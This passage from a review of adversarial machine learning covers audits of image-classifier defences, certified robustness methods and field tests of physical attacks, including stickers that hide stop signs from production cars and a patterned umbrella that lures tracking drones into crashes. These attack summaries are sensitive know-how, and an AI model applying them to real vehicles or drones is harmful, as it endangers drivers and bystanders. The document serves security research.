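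The two remaining papers used forms of adversarial training, and the audit supported their published figures. It found a robust accuracy of 47% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, slightly above the published figure, so the audit's attack was no stronger than the original one.

### Attacks designed for one defence

Athalye and colleagues recommended that every new defence face an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. They compared this to holding back test data until the end. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defence papers including an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen recent defences, twelve for images and one for speech, and weakened or defeated all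 of them.

| Defence (CIFAR-10) | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the largest values in each layer, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Many small classifiers combined by an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
| Several networks trained to disagree about the wrong labels | 48.4% | 0% |
| Averaging over mixtures with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
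| One adversarially trained detector per class | 55% | 37% |

The re-tests needed no new techniques. The original adaptive attacks were often copied from attacks on earlier defences, or designed to optimise a quantity that could improve without bringing the attack closer to success.

The measured accuracy of the networks trained to disagree depended heavily on how thoroughly they were attacked. Their designers had run PGD and two similar attacks for only ten steps. Larger steps reduced the accuracy from 48% to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%. Further steps made no difference, so 10% could easily have been mistaken for the true value. But restarting from other random points reduced it to 7%, and a different type of attack reduced it to zero.

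Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no fixed attack can establish that a defence is robust, because for any given attack someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. A new defence can exploit the standard attack's weaknesses even if its designers do not intend this, and the attack's success against earlier defences does not show whether this has happened.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

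A standard attack is still useful as a minimum requirement. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence and has no parameters that a user could set wrongly. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks. Combining attacks matters because two attacks could each fool the model on a different half of a test set. Each attack alone would then give an accuracy of 50%, although the robust accuracy is zero.

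Three of the four attacks follow gradients, and the fourth uses only the network's outputs. One of the gradient attacks maximises a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid the problem with distillation. With *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest scores and *z*ᵧ for the score of the correct label, it is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the loss, because the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally. This precaution was necessary because, on a CIFAR-10 defence from around 2019, the usual attack had almost no gradients to follow until Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant.

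When AutoAttack was run on more than 50 models from 35 papers, it gave lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. A slightly slower version did so in all but one. For 13 models, the accuracy was more than 10% lower.

RobustBench, the public leaderboard behind Bunzel's comparison, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) excludes networks whose slopes are generally zero, that behave randomly or that solve an optimisation problem for every image, because no standard attack is reliable on them. The software also flags results that look untrustworthy, and anyone may submit a stronger attack. For the three leading CIFAR-10 models shown in the paper, the best additional attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 points. In July 2026, Bunzel still described RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

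The restrictions make the leaderboard more reliable but exclude many proposed defences, including detectors. Like any fixed attack, AutoAttack can also miss flaws that an attack adapted to a particular defence would exploit. It had been run on four of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, and it only partially defeated two of the four, both of which they defeated completely.

### Errors in papers from 2023 and 2024

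These tools and guidelines did not stop bad evaluations from passing peer review. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a paper accepted by one of the main computer security conferences. The accepted paper reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.5. No classifier can achieve this, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square. A classifier that gives this square a single label is right about one time in ten.

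The paper also reported 83% accuracy on unaltered images and 94% under attack, although robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Carlini found an error in the evaluation code, and correcting one line reduced the defence's accuracy to zero. The designers responded by adding a component that the paper had not mentioned, but changing one line defeated that version too. They then made much larger changes to the code, and another one-line change defeated the third version. A paper at the previous year's conference had plotted results for pixel changes of up to 2.5, although the full range from black to white is only 1.

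The course of an attack may not show whether its result can be trusted. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, followed attacks step by step on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The loss rose in much the same way, and the slopes kept much the same direction, in adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the first wrong label separated the networks better, but this is close to a measure of attack success itself. The study suggests that a smooth, well-behaved search is not by itself a sign of robustness, but it covers only one small design, so it is weak evidence about larger networks.

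### How the auditors chose defences

An auditor can gain more attention by breaking a defence than by confirming one, so a list of broken defences may exaggerate how often defences fail. Carlini's examples from 2023 and 2024 stood out because their errors were obvious, and they are weak evidence about the average paper.

The larger audits are less open to this objection. Athalye and colleagues took every paper at one conference that met their criteria, and Carlini and Wagner took the earliest detection papers. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences by hand, one for each idea, but they fixed the list in advance and published all the results. They had expected the detectors trained separately for each class to survive. All thirteen defences failed, but because they were chosen by hand, this result does not estimate the failure rate among all defences.

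Croce and Hein tested the most models and reported the least severe results. They found that nearly all the published figures were too high, but only about a quarter by more than 10%. Their results were less severe partly because their collection included many adversarially trained models, and perhaps also because a fixed attack misses errors that an adaptive one would find.

Adversarial training is the main exception to the pattern. Croce and Hein called it one of the few approaches that nobody had defeated, and Croce and colleagues note that the networks of Mądry and of Zhang have withstood many thorough evaluations. They add that so many researchers have attacked these two networks that some attacks may now be overfitted to them. Adversarial training needs a strong attack during training, as Mądry and colleagues had found. Thermometer encoding and the method that keeps only the largest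 values both made adversarially trained networks less robust, because they obstructed the attack used in training.

### What an attack can prove

Anyone can verify that an attack makes a network mislabel a given image by measuring the change to the image and running the network, without trusting the auditor or knowing how the attack works. Twelve of the thirteen teams whose defences Tramèr and colleagues re-tested confirmed the results. Such results refute a defence's stated accuracy, but not necessarily the idea behind it. One of the thirteen defences used a network trained on images with many pixels removed and then reconstructed. The auditors could not reduce that network's accuracy on its own below 10%, so the training had made it somewhat more robust than an ordinary network.

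A failed attack proves only that one search, with a certain amount of effort, found no adversarial example. Even Carlini and Wagner's attacks sometimes failed at first. One of the ten detectors caught 60% of the images from an attack they had designed for it, until they changed the quantity that the attack optimised.

Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 37% accuracy for the detectors trained separately for each class because both the defence and their attack were simple, the defence showed no signs of gradient masking, and doubling the attack's steps and adding more starting points lowered accuracy by only one more point. That makes 37% a credible estimate, but it is still an upper bound on accuracy under attack. A lower bound requires a proof that covers every permitted change. Croce and colleagues leave such proofs out of their leaderboard because the guaranteed accuracy is often far below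 the accuracy measured under attack.

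## Mathematical proofs of robustness

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters the model's answer on a given image. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot distinguish testing, which searches for failures, from verification, which gives an argument that rules them out. A test that finds *n* failures shows that there are at least *n*, but a security engineer needs to know that there are at most *n*.

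A model's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and that also have a certificate. This provides the missing lower bound on robust accuracy:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}$$

The upper bound from attacks and the lower bound from verification can be far apart. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 41.6% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, which could change each input value by up to 8/255. A verification program given up to ten minutes per image could not certify any of the first 500. The network may well be nearly as robust as its accuracy under attack suggests, but this has not been proved. De Palma also trained networks to be easy to verify. Their accuracy averaged 36.4% under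 attack and 35.1% certified, which leaves little doubt about their robust accuracy. But their accuracy on unaltered images was only 55.2%, compared with 78.2% for the adversarially trained network.

### Exact search through linear pieces

Many networks consist of weighted sums and ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Fixing which of the two each ReLU does turns the whole network into a single linear formula. For each such case, a standard algorithm called the simplex method can determine whether any input in a region produces a wrong answer. The difficulty is that a network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

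*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that skips most of these cases. It extends the simplex method, which starts from trial values and repairs one violated constraint at a time. Reluplex also lets a unit's output temporarily fail to match its input, and treats the mismatch as another violation to repair. It splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is positive and one where it is negative, only after repairing the same unit five times. It also calculates limits on each unit's input, and if these show that the input is always positive or always negative, the unit needs no split. After splits on about 10% of the units, the limits often made splitting the rest unnecessary. The worst case is still exponential, and Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete.

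Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 units and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and recommends a turn or reports "clear of conflict". Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. The researchers considered this insufficient for the networks because their inputs vary continuously, so a fault could lie between any two tested encounters.

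Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in two kinds of situation with another aircraft directly ahead. The two proofs took about 11 hours in total. Proving a different property for 41 networks took more than four days, and the program ran out of time on four more. On one network, Reluplex found an input for which the advice differed from that of the lookup table the networks were meant to replace. Testing in simulation had already revealed the same discrepancy.

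### Bound propagation on two neurons

A faster method calculates a range for every unit instead of searching through cases. For example, a network might have one input *x* and two hidden units, max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*). Its output is their sum, and it classifies the input as "A" if the output is below 0.8. For *x* = 0.1 the output is 0.1, so the network classifies it as "A".

Suppose an attacker may change *x* by up to 0.2. Then *x* lies between −0.1 and 0.3, the first unit between 0 and 0.3, and the second between 0 and 0.1. The output is at most 0.4, so no permitted change can alter the answer.

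With a budget of 0.5, *x* lies between −0.4 and 0.6. The first unit is at most 0.6 and the second at most 0.4, so the calculated limit on the output is 1.0. This is above 0.8, so the method gives no certificate. The answer is still safe, because the two units can never both be positive and the output never exceeds 0.6. The method cannot detect this because it tracks each unit separately. Kohli and colleagues describe a related method as "sound but incomplete", meaning that its certificates are correct but a missing certificate does not show that an answer is unsafe.

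Splitting the problem by the sign of *x* solves it here. If *x* is positive, the second unit is zero and the output is at most 0.6. If *x* is negative, the first unit is zero and the output is at most 0.4. Leading verification programs combine fast bounds with splits of this kind. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

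*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the corresponding rule for a whole layer with weights *W*. If the inputs lie within ε of *x*₀, the outputs lie within |*W*|ε of *Wx*₀, where |*W*| is *W* with its minus signs removed. Because the rule does not let deviations cancel, the ranges of an ordinary network tend to widen from layer to layer until they are useless. However, the calculation is fast enough to repeat at every training step, so a network can learn weights that keep its ranges narrow. De Palma notes the surprising finding that the loosest bounds work best for this kind of training, apparently because they vary more smoothly as the weights change.

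These proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. An input very close to a decision boundary can therefore be a counterexample on one machine and not on another. Ladner and colleagues had to specify a fixed software version for judging such cases. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this meant its results were not fully guaranteed.

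### Randomized smoothing

Exact search and bound propagation both follow a network's calculations layer by layer, which becomes harder as networks grow. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided this by certifying a different classifier built on top of the network. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the network gives that answer with probability *p*<sub>A</sub>, and any other answer with probability at most *p*<sub>B</sub>. Then no change with an ℓ2 norm below *R* can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

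$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

If σ is 0.5, *p*<sub>A</sub> is 0.99 and *p*<sub>B</sub> is 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, and *R* is 0.25 × 4.652, or 1.16.

Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to the nearest error gives the same 1.16 for an error rate of 1%. The formula is only an estimate for an ordinary network, but Cohen and colleagues proved it for the smoothed classifier by working out which network would be the worst case.

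Consider two classes, and all the networks that give the right answer on a share *p*<sub>A</sub> of the noisy copies. After the image moves by δ, the network that does worst is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the move. Its share of right answers is then

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

The probability that the network returns the correct class under noise stays above one half, and the vote stays correct, as long as the input moves by less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>). This holds for every network with the same *p*<sub>A</sub>, so the theorem needs no information about the network's design or size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

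Random sampling can support a guarantee here because the smoothed classifier's answer is a vote among noisy copies of the image. Random noise had been a very poor test of the digit networks of 2013 because sampling misses the rare points where a network fails, but such points hardly affect the vote. The only unknown is the share of copies that get each label, and sampling estimates this just as a test set estimates an error rate. The theorem then covers every direction in which an attacker could move the image. The guarantee applies only to the vote, and the underlying network may be as easy to fool as before.

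Because the shares are estimates, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to calculate a lower bound on *p*<sub>A</sub> with 99.9% confidence. They set *p*<sub>B</sub> to 1 minus that bound. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the winning label, the bound is about 0.989, and the radius in the example shrinks from 1.16 to 1.15. Even if all 100,000 do, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is only about 1.9.

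Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 10,000 certificates could include about ten false ones. That chance comes from the random noise, so it also applies to an image chosen by an attacker, provided new noise is drawn for that image.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card. A vote among only 100 copies of the photograph took 0.15 seconds, but it gave no certificate and was too close to call for 12% of photographs.

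### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 limiting how much each layer can stretch a change, and a further method grew out of this idea. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) surveys networks designed so that no layer can stretch a change. The product of the layers' bounds is then 1, compared with about 790,000 for AlexNet, and if the top score leads the second by 1, no change up to 0.71 long can alter the answer. This certificate requires only one run of the network and has no sampling error. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), networks of this kind and randomized smoothing give the best current results for ℓ2 budgets.

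Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled these networks up to 2 billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. The table compares their results with those of De Palma, who used bounds and splitting, and with the 2019 smoothing result.

| Source and network | Data | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma, 7 layers | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| De Palma, 7 layers | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 55.2% | 35.1% |
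| De Palma, 7 layers | ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels | ℓ∞ 1/255 | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| Hu and colleagues, 512 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, 512 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet | ℓ2 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet | ℓ2 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
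| Cohen and colleagues, ResNet-50 with smoothing | ImageNet (500 images) | ℓ2 1.0 | 57% | 37% |

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the best models reach about 75% accuracy under attack, more than twice De Palma's certified accuracy. De Palma's result is the best for ordinary ReLU networks, but networks designed to limit how much they amplify input changes achieve higher certified accuracy at this perturbation size.

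The 2019 smoothing result is still well ahead of the 2026 network on ImageNet at radius 1.0. Newer smoothing methods first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits this step with the best results. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the cleaned copies that are hardest for it, which raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits from 89.8% to 92.0% at a radius of 1.25. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, but absolute certainty currently comes with a large loss of accuracy. Training their largest ImageNet network also takes considerable computing power, about 18 minutes per pass through the data on a machine with eight H100 graphics processors.

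All these budgets are small. A change of length 1.0, spread evenly over a photograph of 150,528 values, is less than one brightness step per value. The changes that made AlexNet classify photographs as ostriches in 2013 would have a length of about 2.5 in such a photograph. The 2019 smoothing method certified 19% of photographs at a radius of 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, so most photographs still had no proof of protection against the 2013 attack.

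Transformers, the design behind current language models, are even harder to certify. Their attention layers can amplify a change in their input without limit, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The 2026 verification contest included an image network with 138 million parameters, but the two vision transformers in the contest had only two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60% on unaltered images.

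### The choice of what to prove

Larger networks and better bounds would not remove two limits that Goodfellow and Papernot described in 2017. A certificate covers the neighbourhood of one known image, and nobody can list the images that a system will receive. A system can partly get around this by certifying its answer to each image as it arrives. But Brau and colleagues point out that such a certificate shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. A network that confidently mistakes a bus for an ostrich can have a valid certificate for that answer. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but it predicts performance on future images only under the same i.i.d. assumption as an ordinary test score.

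The other limit is the shape of the neighbourhood that a proof covers. Researchers use small norm balls because people agree that every image inside one shows the same thing. The set of all pictures of that thing is much larger, and its shape is so irregular that nobody knows how to define it mathematically. Moving the camera slightly can change pixels by far more than any budget in the table, even though the object is the same.

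A proof of robustness shows only that a system meets its specification, the formal statement of what the system should do. For example, a classifier that gave every picture the same label would be certified robust to changes of any size, even where that label was wrong. Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that correct behaviour is often difficult to state precisely. Anyone trying to prove that a system is aligned would face the same difficulty.

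Correct behavior was easier to specify for the aircraft networks, because their five inputs are physical quantities and one rule can cover a whole range of encounters. Even so, Reluplex found that 35 of 36 networks violated the rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The networks tended to repeat their previous advice, and Katz and colleagues report that this turned out to be acceptable, so the fault was in the rule. They left for later work the question of whether an aircraft that followed the networks' advice would avoid a collision.

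## Field tests with cameras, cars and printed objects

Certificates and most laboratory attacks deal with exact pixel values. Someone who alters a road sign cannot set those values, because the printer, light, camera and distance change them before a network receives the image. A product such as a car also processes many video frames before it acts. Since 2016, researchers have tested how well attacks work under these conditions.

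### Printed photographs

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered ImageNet photographs to fool a network called Inception v3. They changed no pixel value by more than 16 steps out of 255, which people see as faint noise if they see it at all. They printed the altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and ran the network on the resulting photos. They held the phone by hand in ordinary indoor light and pointed it roughly straight at the page. This test is the closest of the early physical tests to the experiments of 2013.

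For each attack, they used 102 randomly chosen images. The table gives the network's accuracy when the limit was 16 steps:

| Attack | Altered files | Photographs of altered prints | Photographs of unaltered prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (fast gradient sign method) | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Repeated small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

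The most effective attack on the files was the least effective on the photographs, and with a limit of 4 steps it had almost no effect on them. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that printing and photographing destroy the fine combinations of pixel values this attack depended on. They had not adapted any of the attacks to the camera, so an attack designed for it could be more effective.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with limits of 2 to 16 steps. Printing again destroyed the ordinary attacks, but an attack that allowed for the printer's distortions reduced accuracy to zero in many cases. A physical change too faint to notice can therefore still work, at least on a flat printed page.

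### The dispute over moving vehicles

As a car approaches a sign, its camera records the sign from changing distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that earlier physical tests had ignored this. Those tests, including one in which printed glasses fooled a face-recognition system, had relied on single photographs taken from close range.

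Lu and colleagues attacked YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in a whole scene. They printed stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by the most effective of three attacks. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones. They then attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. It once labelled a sign a sports ball, for only two frames.

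Lu and colleagues concluded that a car taking a majority vote over recent frames would usually decide correctly. They left open whether anyone could make a pattern that works from most viewpoints. If no one could, they wrote, adversarial examples might be reduced to "a curiosity with little practical impact".

The evidence for this conclusion was weak. At 1.5 metres the detector already missed 72% of the ordinary signs, which left few correct detections for an attack to prevent. The attacks were also designed for one fixed view, so their failure is little evidence that attacks designed for a moving camera would fail. Researchers had made the same mistake when they tested new defences with old attacks.

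Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, looked for alterations that work on average over many simulated views. Let *t* be a random view from a chosen distribution *T* of angles, distances and lighting conditions. Their measure of success for an altered object *x′* is the probability that the classifier *f* gives it the attacker's chosen label:

$$P_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x'))=y_{\text{target}}\big]$$

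In simulation, the average was 96.4% for 1,000 flat images and 83.4% for 200 pairings of a 3D object with a wrong label. They then 3D-printed two of the objects and photographed each 100 times from various viewpoints. Inception v3 classified the altered turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and classified it correctly in 2. It classified the altered baseball as an espresso in 59 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 31 and classified it correctly in 10. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

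These results showed that adversarial objects can fool a classifier from many viewpoints, at least when the attacker knows the classifier's weights. Athalye and colleagues called them conclusive evidence of a practical concern for real-world systems, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two printed objects and one network. They also found that fooling the classifier across a wider range of views generally requires a larger change, and the patterns on their objects were visible.

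### Altered stop signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) covered a full-sized stop sign with a printed poster or put stickers on it so that a classifier would classify it as a particular speed limit sign. The two classifiers they attacked had test accuracies of 91% and 95.7%. The second had also correctly classified 99.4% of their own 181 photographs of ordinary stop signs.

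The researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions for the stationary test, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by test, they filmed the sign with a phone on a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of pictures that the classifier labelled with the chosen speed limit.

| Alteration | Classifier's test accuracy | Stationary test | Drive-by test |
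|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | 91% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling written graffiti | 91% | 66.7% | not tested |
| Black and white stickers | 95.7% | 80% | 87.5% |

A majority vote over frames would not have corrected errors this frequent.

Eykholt and colleagues describe the changes as "visible, but inconspicuous". A camera has to register the changes from a distance, so they can't be too faint, and the researchers made the stickers look like ordinary vandalism. A driver would notice the stickers, unlike the imperceptible changes to the 2013 photograph, but would still read the sign as a stop sign.

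The researchers had also cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame. With looser, partly random crops, the share of pictures given the chosen label fell to 70% on one classifier and 60% on the other, but the share given any wrong label was still 90% and 100%, respectively.

The next dispute was about the cropping. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same footage. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. A detector has to find the sign itself, and the box it draws rarely fits exactly, so the pattern reaches the labelling step shifted and resized. Lu and colleagues thought this might disrupt any adversarial pattern, and wrote that there was no evidence of one that could fool a detector.

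Two months later, three of the same four researchers made a physical stop sign that fooled a detector (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017). A tiny change was enough to hide a stop sign from Faster R-CNN in a single picture, but hiding it across a whole video took large, obvious changes. On a physical sign, only the most extreme of their three patterns worked well, and its success depended on the background. Against trees, Faster R-CNN detected a bright print of this pattern in 1 of 35 frames, but against the sky it detected the same print in 22 of 24 frames at close range.

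Lu and colleagues had little success with patterns confined to a small part of the sign. Eykholt's group soon did better with an improved version of its attack. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reports that two rectangular stickers hid a stop sign from YOLO in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. A full poster hid it in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors.

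By 2018, physical objects had fooled both classifiers and detectors from a range of viewpoints. Lu and colleagues were wrong about what was possible, but right that results for a classifier on cropped pictures do not carry over to a detector. Results for a detector likewise do not carry over to a car that uses one.

### Tests on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they do not say which results belong to which car. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed-limit signs, including one that recognises both.

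The researchers chose the three published attacks that had made physical signs undetectable to models other than the one they were made for. These were the 2018 attack by Eykholt's group and two later ones, from 2019 and 2022. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they made each pattern for two publicly available detectors and relied on it also working on the cars. None of the attacks had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them with advice from the original developers.

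The tests took place on sunny afternoons on the roof of a car park, at its speed limit of 5 miles per hour. Each run began about 50 metres from the sign. An attack counted as successful if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it. The researchers tested all 30 combinations of three attacks, two source detectors and five functions, running each combination three times.

| Attack | Success on other models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
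|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Together | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The other 28 combinations had no effect in any run. Both successes were against one car's recognition of stop signs, and both worked in all three runs. No attack worked against the same car's recognition of speed limits. The 2022 attack never worked, although it was the most successful in its original paper, which had reported success against an unnamed commercial car.

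All five functions recognised the unaltered sign in every run, so an ordinary test would have given them the same perfect score without showing which one an attacker could defeat.

With only three runs per combination, a pattern that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight, and three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37% at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues argue that unanimous results make a significance test unnecessary, but this is too strong for any single combination. The overall finding is better supported because it rests on 84 failed runs.

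They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is better read as the combined market share of five brands, because it counts every car those brands sold, includes a brand they did not test, and assumes that all of a brand's models behave alike.

The 6.67% is a share of the combinations researchers chose to try. It does not measure how often drivers will meet an altered sign, because every field test starts with a deliberate attack.

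### How a stored sign affects attacks

Wang and colleagues suspected that many of the attacks had failed because of how the cars handled signs over time. To check, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present after 60 seconds. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for at most about three seconds. The three cars apparently store the sign's type and position until they have passed it.

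To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could store it. To fake a sign, it has to work only once. Suppose there are *m* such moments during the approach, and the attack works at each with probability *x*, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{hide})=x^m \qquad\qquad P(\text{fake})=1-(1-x)^m$$

With five moments and *x* at 0.5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking succeeds 97% of the time. The usual measure, the share of frames in which an attack works, would be 50% for both. The real difference is probably smaller, because the moments in one approach are not independent: they share the same light and sign.

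Wang and colleagues used a more detailed version of this formula to reassess the three attacks on detectors whose weights the attacker knew. Outdoors, the attacks hid a printed stop sign in 57%, 87% and 48% of frames. With memory included, the estimated success rates fell to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%. The ranking of the 2019 paper's two methods also reversed. Measured by frames, its method for hiding signs was about three times as successful as its method for faking them. With memory included, faking had an estimated success rate of 87.6%, nearly twice that of hiding.

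The calculation is convincing within its limits, but the tests do not show that memory protected the cars. The one car without this kind of memory withstood all six patterns, and the function that failed was in a car that has it. The low test speed may also have helped the cars. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 miles per hour and less than 4 seconds at 30, so a car at normal speed would have far fewer chances to store the sign. By the researchers' formula, hiding a sign should be easier on an ordinary road than it was on the roof.

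They did not try to make the four cars detect fake signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the recognition systems of two production vehicles often mistook its patterns, which look to people like logos or street art, for traffic signs. This is some evidence for the prediction that faking is the easier attack.

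### Steering and drones

Storing detections is one of several ways a complete system can change the outcome of an attack. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) had already examined this for attacks that hide objects from a detector. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), it found that attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of objects could have no effect once tracking, planning and control were running too. Other parts of a system do not always correct an error in perception, however. The 2026 paper also cites an experiment in which patches on the road made an automated lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver could react.

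In *Beyond Crash* (2026), patterns on a phone screen controlled the steering of a physical test vehicle. The vehicle completed the researchers' whole planned sequence in both environments they tried, despite camera noise and changes in lighting. Without the patterns, its average steering angle stayed within 1.4 degrees of straight ahead. These results are strong evidence that such control is possible on that platform, but not that it would work on a production car.

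A drone's control system can make an attack stronger. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) studied drones that automatically follow a person, a type that some US police departments use. The drone draws a box around the person and flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. The researchers gave the person an umbrella with a pattern that makes the box shrink, so the drone flies closer as if the person were moving away. The pattern is designed to keep working as the drone approaches.

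Xie and colleagues tested the umbrella on a drone they had built, using a tracking model they knew, and the umbrella drew the drone dangerously close in every trial. It also drew in three consumer drones whose software they had no access to, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1. Some demonstrations ended with a captured or crashed drone. The researchers note that a criminal might use the umbrella to avoid the police, or someone might use it to try to stop a stalker.

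System-level safeguards can also help. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues attacked deployed products that had millions of users and to which they had full access. When a physical adversarial object appeared on video, the network's outputs varied widely from frame to frame, and the researchers suggest treating that inconsistency as a warning sign. Even with complete knowledge of the software, attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so a system that stops responding after several suspicious inputs would make attacks harder.

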